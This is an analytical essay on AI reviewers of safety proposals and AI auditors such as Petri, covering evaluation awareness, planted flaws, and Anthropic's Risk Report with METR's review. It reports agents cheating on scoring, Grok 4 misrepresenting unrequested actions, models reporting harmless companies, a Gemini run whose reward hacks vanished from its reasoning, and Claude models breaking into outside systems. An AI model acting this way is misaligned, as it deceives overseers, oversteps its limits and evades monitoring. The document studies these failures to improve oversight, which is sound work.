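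A method can also score well while causing harm that the score doesn't measure. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the test could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The model's ability to follow precise instructions fell with all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Some agents also tried to exploit the scoring. Of the 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

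### Predicting results in advance

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Wen, Si and colleagues, gives better evidence that a model can learn research intuition. They trained a model on pairs of competing ideas from published papers, along with the results, to predict which idea would do better. On new pairs, it predicted the winner more accurately than human experts did. Leading models without this specific training did no better than chance, even though they had been trained on an enormous amount of research.

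Unlike the AI researchers above, this model had to judge an idea before seeing its score. The result suggests that descriptions of research ideas contain cues to whether the ideas will work, and that a model can learn those cues from recorded outcomes. But published papers are a selected sample, because ideas that failed completely often go unpublished. A benchmark result is also a much narrower outcome than whether a project made AI safer.

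More recent comparisons also suggest that AI does better when its choices have measurable results. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models choose experiments after seeing the results of earlier ones, and the best model beats human experts. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. A question's importance is harder to establish than a fault in a study's design, which a reader can point to.

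Models are better at presenting research ideas than at coming up with promising ones. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with papers published by researchers. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. These ratings are expert opinions too, though, and the papers had an advantage because they described finished work.

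### Too few cues or too little feedback?

The TASTE scores may be poor because a proposal's text contains few reliable cues to its quality, which would make this a low-validity environment. The researchers' near-random agreement before discussion fits this explanation. Reliable cues may also be scarce because a project's value may depend on how AI systems behave several years from now.

The other explanation is that the cues exist but models haven't had the feedback to learn them. Baig and colleagues found some support for this when they asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more practical and more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty predicted the researchers' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51) but had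 almost no correlation with the models' own preferences, so the models could detect a useful cue but gave it little weight.

That cue predicts what experts like, which may not be what works. Showing models examples of the researchers' past judgments also gave mixed results. When models already had the scoring instructions, adding examples raised Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models often used crude rules based on, for example, which techniques a certain researcher tended to favour. This doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a few dozen examples in a prompt are much weaker feedback than the thousands of results on which a model can train.

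Both explanations are probably right about different parts of a proposal. Reviewers could probably learn to predict whether a training method will reduce deception on a benchmark, and they mainly lack feedback. Learning to predict whether that reduction will matter for a much more capable system is harder, because the text may offer few cues and the answer may come too late to learn from.

TASTE can't distinguish between the explanations, because it doesn't include the results of carrying out the proposals. Researchers could get those results by writing down what would count as success and then carrying out a random sample of proposals, including some that reviewers had rejected. If models trained on many such results still couldn't predict new ones, the text of a proposal probably contains too few cues to how it will turn out. This would be expensive, since each proposal describes about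 four months' work for two people, but short pilot studies could test parts of many proposals.

The explanations call for different responses from an overseer. If there are few cues, a confident verdict deserves little weight, whether it comes from an expert or a model, and waiting for a better model won't help much. The overseer would do better to fund small pilots of several different plans. If feedback is the problem, the overseer should still discount today's verdicts but record them alongside what happened, so that developers can train the next reviewer on real outcomes.

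### Objections and verdicts

An AI reviewer may call a safety plan fundamentally flawed without giving a reason that anyone can check. TASTE did not test such flags, but it gives a rough idea of how informative they are. If a judge picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time, its choice multiplies the odds that the chosen proposal is better by only 1.5 (60/40). If the overseer thought the plan had a 20% chance of being fundamentally flawed, an equally weak flag would raise that to about 27%. An overseer who let such a reviewer choose between pairs of proposals would, 40% of the time, discard the one that experts preferred.

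A specific objection can be much more useful, because the overseer can judge it without relying on the reviewer's taste. The objection may be false, but it is usually quick to check. If the reviewer claims that somebody has already done the study, the overseer can look up the paper. If it claims the plan has no suitable comparison group, they can read the plan.

Suppose the earlier proposal about evading a monitor planned 50 attacks in each condition, and that seeing records of earlier runs raised the success rate from 20% to 30%. A reviewer might object that the experiment would probably miss this difference. The overseer can check that objection with a standard calculation, which gives the experiment about a one in five chance of detecting the difference. With about 290 attacks in each condition, the chance would be 80%.

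This objection is correct, but it justifies a larger experiment, not a rejection. Baig and colleagues similarly told their researchers not to mark a proposal down for using the wrong model or dataset, because a team could easily change that during the project. When an objection is correct, the overseer still has to ask whether the team could fix the problem without abandoning the plan.

Some specific objections can't be checked in advance. For example, a reviewer may predict that a method that works on small models will fail on large ones. The overseer can ask the reviewer what early result would support that prediction, then have the team start with the part of the project that would test for it. If the reviewer can't name one, its prediction deserves little more weight than an overall verdict on the proposal.

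An overseer should also keep separate records of a reviewer's objections and its verdicts. A reviewer could be right about 80% of the missing controls it reports and still be no better than chance at choosing which project to fund. A good record of finding missing controls would justify checking the reviewer's objections, but not letting it reject plans.

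## AI auditors looking for misbehaviour

A developer can put a finished model in a difficult situation today and read the record of what it does, whereas it may take months to find out whether a safety proposal works. But a model may misbehave in only a few of an enormous number of situations, so finding the misbehaviour can take a lot of reading. Developers therefore use AI auditors, models that examine other models for misbehaviour.

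Anthropic released an open-source auditing tool called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes in plain language what to test, such as whether a model that manages a company's email would use blackmail to protect its goals. An auditor model plans the test, writes the users' messages, invents tools such as an inbox, and makes up a result each time the tested model uses one. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on traits such as deception and sycophancy.

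The first trial of Petri covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of instructions to 181. Two auditors tested each model on all of them, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the project to Meridian Labs. According to its *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs works on Petri with a team from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

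### What a score means

A high score flags a transcript, and a person can check the flag by reading it. For example, xAI's model Grok 4 scored unusually high for deceiving users. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that Grok 4 would take actions nobody had requested and then misrepresent them when questioned. But a transcript only shows what the model did in a simulation, so reading it can't establish how the model behaves with real users.

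The average score depends on the choice of scenarios, so it is not the probability that a model will misbehave. Suppose a model scores 1 on 20 of 100 scenarios and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.2. Adding 100 scenarios that give it no reason to misbehave would halve the average without changing the model. Anthropic therefore advises using the scores mainly to compare models on the same scenarios.

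Anthropic's announcements of Petri and Petri 2.0 give no figure for how often the judges agree with human readers. In them, Anthropic recommends reading transcripts as well as tracking scores. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, notes that judges may inherit biases, such as penalising ambiguous answers too heavily, and often share an underlying model with the system they are testing. In Petri 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both judges and tested models, so each scored some of its own transcripts. Having three judges from different companies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

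An overseer can measure how often people agree with the AI judges by having them label transcripts without seeing the judges' scores. The sample has to include low-scoring transcripts. If people read only the 20 most alarming of 362 transcripts, they learn how many of those flags are right but not what the judges missed. Even if they also read 50 of the other 342 and find no misbehaviour, up to about 6% of those 342 could still contain some, which is around 20 transcripts, as many as the judges flagged.

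### Clean water and sugar in candy

Some of the clearest false alarms in Petri's first trial came from the models being tested. Anthropic gave them routine jobs at fictional companies, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Several models tried to report the company, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy.

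Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following narrative patterns more than trying to prevent harm. A secret document about dumping something in the ocean resembles the start of many stories about corporate crime. The models apparently recognised the kind of story without working out whether anyone would be hurt. An AI code reviewer may similarly flag sound code because it looks like a familiar kind of bug.

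A further experiment supports this explanation. Anthropic removed one element of the scenario at a time and measured how readily seven models reported the company. Removing the wrongdoing reduced reporting, but removing the instruction that gave the model freedom to act generally reduced it more. If the models were concerned mainly with harm, removing the wrongdoing should have had the larger effect. The models may also have guessed that they were being tested and that the test called for a dramatic response, which would produce similar results.

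These models date from 2025, but whistleblowing remains a concern. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists coaching whistleblowers among four failures observed in newer models in experimental scenarios.

An AI monitor of other AI systems could mistake a routine deletion of old files for a cover-up. An overseer can test for this kind of error by rewriting a flagged transcript so that the act is clearly harmless and everything else stays the same. If the monitor still flags the transcript, it is probably responding to the story around the act rather than the act itself.

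### Tests that the model recognises

Many capable models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. Some clues are unavoidable. For example, a test of whether a model abuses sensitive information has to give it sensitive information. Other clues come from careless simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a temptation that is too obvious.

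Petri 2.0 addresses the careless clues in two ways. A classifier checks each of the auditor's turns and triggers a rewrite of any that are too unrealistic, and researchers revised the seed instructions by hand. Together, the two changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, but this figure covers only awareness stated in the model's output. Anthropic expects the changes to reduce unstated awareness too, but has no concrete evidence of how much.

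After the changes, several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which an overseer could mistake for better behaviour. Researchers who read the transcripts found that some models had missed the temptations, which now came later and sat among ordinary material. Those models' low scores don't show how they would have responded if they had noticed.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme later gave the auditor system prompts, tools and code from real deployments. They had models compare an audit with a real transcript and choose the real one. The models picked the audit 4.6% of the time before the change and 32.8% after it. A rate of 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. The rate at which the tested models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This is some evidence that recognising a test had not affected cheating much, but models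 could still usually recognise the improved audits, so the researchers could not see what the tested models would do in a fully convincing one.

### Flaws planted on purpose

To measure how often an auditor detects flaws, researchers need models with known flaws. They can train a model to have a hidden flaw, such as a habit of flattering users, and give it to an auditor without revealing the flaw. They should also include unaltered models. Otherwise, an auditor that flagged every model for flattery would score perfectly whenever flattery was the planted flaw.

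When it released Petri, Anthropic said its earlier 2025 research had found that auditing agents "can reliably flag concerning behaviors in many settings." How much this should reassure an overseer depends on which settings and how many models were tested. Creating a model with a planted flaw takes work, so such tests tend to be small. If an auditor finds eight of ten planted flaws, its true recall on flaws of that kind could be from about 44% to 97%.

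Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and they usually train the model to show one distinct behaviour often enough to confirm that the training worked. A natural flaw may be a side effect of training that appears only when several circumstances coincide. Inserted bugs in code were often easier to find than real ones, and the same may well be true of planted flaws in models. But planted flaws could be harder to find if the researchers trained the model to conceal them.

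Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes natural failures that few people would have thought to plant. During tests of hacking ability, Claude models broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The failures depended on this false information and the faulty setup as well as on the models. An auditor testing the models in a correctly isolated simulation could have seen the same actions and had no reason to think they would harm anyone.

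Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws on both kinds of evidence. It claims that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. According to the report, experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones each make it "unlikely" that such misalignment was missed. Experience with adversarially designed training, which tries to make models go wrong, makes it only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic therefore also seems to put less weight on deliberately created flaws.

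Several modest reassurances can add up to a strong one, but only if their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose the chance of a hidden problem is 10%, and three investigations find nothing, each of which would halve the odds on its own. The chance falls to about 1.4% if their errors are independent, but only to about 5%, the same as after one investigation, if all three would miss the same problem for the same reason. Evaluation awareness could cause such a shared failure, and the *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

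### How training destroyed a good cue

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can be a very good cue for misbehaviour, because a model that plans to cheat on a task often writes its plan where a monitor can read it. The cheating is usually reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

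*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

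Under the penalty, the model could improve its score either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Training rewards both equally, and here the model mostly learned to stop writing about its shortcuts.

The next table starts from 100 shortcuts and assumes that their number rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
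| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that read the reasoning and recognised every mention of a shortcut would have reported about 10% fewer shortcuts, and one that counted suspicious words would have reported 61% fewer. Developers using either monitor would have thought the model was improving while it was getting worse. Precision may not have changed, because a model that wrote about taking a shortcut may have been just as likely to take one as before, but recall fell, so more shortcuts went unflagged.

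The absence of a flag also became less reassuring. If the model took shortcuts in 10% of its solutions at the start, about 1.2% of the solutions that didn't mention a shortcut would still have contained one. By the end, about 5% would have.

Google's evidence that the penalty caused the change is fairly good. In a comparable run where the part of training that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. However, one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model, and signs of hacking are only an indirect measure of the amount of hacking. Google noticed the problem because it had a second cue, the solutions, which didn't depend on what the model wrote about itself.

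Kahneman and Klein's first condition requires a stable relationship between cues and outcomes. A model in training may not meet it, because the model can change in response to whatever developers reward or penalise, whereas a fire doesn't burn differently once commanders have learned to read smoke. The original cue was valid, and an experienced monitor would have had good reason to trust it. The monitor's experience would then have become misleading, with no sign of the change in the text. The Go programs had trouble with rings because the position was unusual, but here the reasoning may have looked more ordinary than before.

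Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The same caution applies to audits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game the benchmarks. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests and cues out of training and occasionally checking whether they agree with the ones used daily.

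### What silence from an auditor shows

Let *r* be the auditor's recall and *f* the share of sound models or transcripts that it wrongly flags. When it flags nothing, the odds of a problem are multiplied by

(1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*).

If the chance of a serious problem was 10% beforehand and the auditor raises no false alarms, its silence has the following effect.

| Share of such problems the auditor would find | Chance of a problem after it finds nothing |
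|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |

All three auditors could report that they found no problems. That report would be strong evidence from the first auditor and almost none from the last, so an overseer has to ask which problems the auditor could have found.

The auditor also has to scan the right transcripts, because a lack of flags is no evidence that unscanned transcripts are clean. Anthropic discovered the first three break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It had gathered these with an AI agent's help, but had missed some transcripts of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the missing transcripts in August 2026 while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in among them.

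Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, like a test with planted flaws, except that these flaws occurred naturally. But four incidents is a small sample, and a search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still have a 24% chance of finding all four. The four were also alike, since they came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. The result is good evidence that there were few other break-ins of this kind, but weaker evidence about misbehaviour that would leave different traces.

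METR drew a similar distinction when it assessed the August *Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

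These judgments are consistent because METR agreed with the conclusion for a different reason. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A clean audit would support that conclusion only if it could have found the problem, but limited capabilities keep the risk low even if the models are misaligned in ways nobody has noticed.

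METR's review was light and based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reading a company's account of its own tests can reveal gaps in the argument, but it can't show how many flaws those tests would miss. An outside evaluator could measure that by giving Anthropic's auditors models with flaws that only the evaluator knows about.

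METR thought the risk was low mainly because the model's capabilities were limited. That reason may not hold for a more capable model, even if it passes the same audits. The overseer would then have to rely on the audits' ability to find misalignment, which METR doubted.
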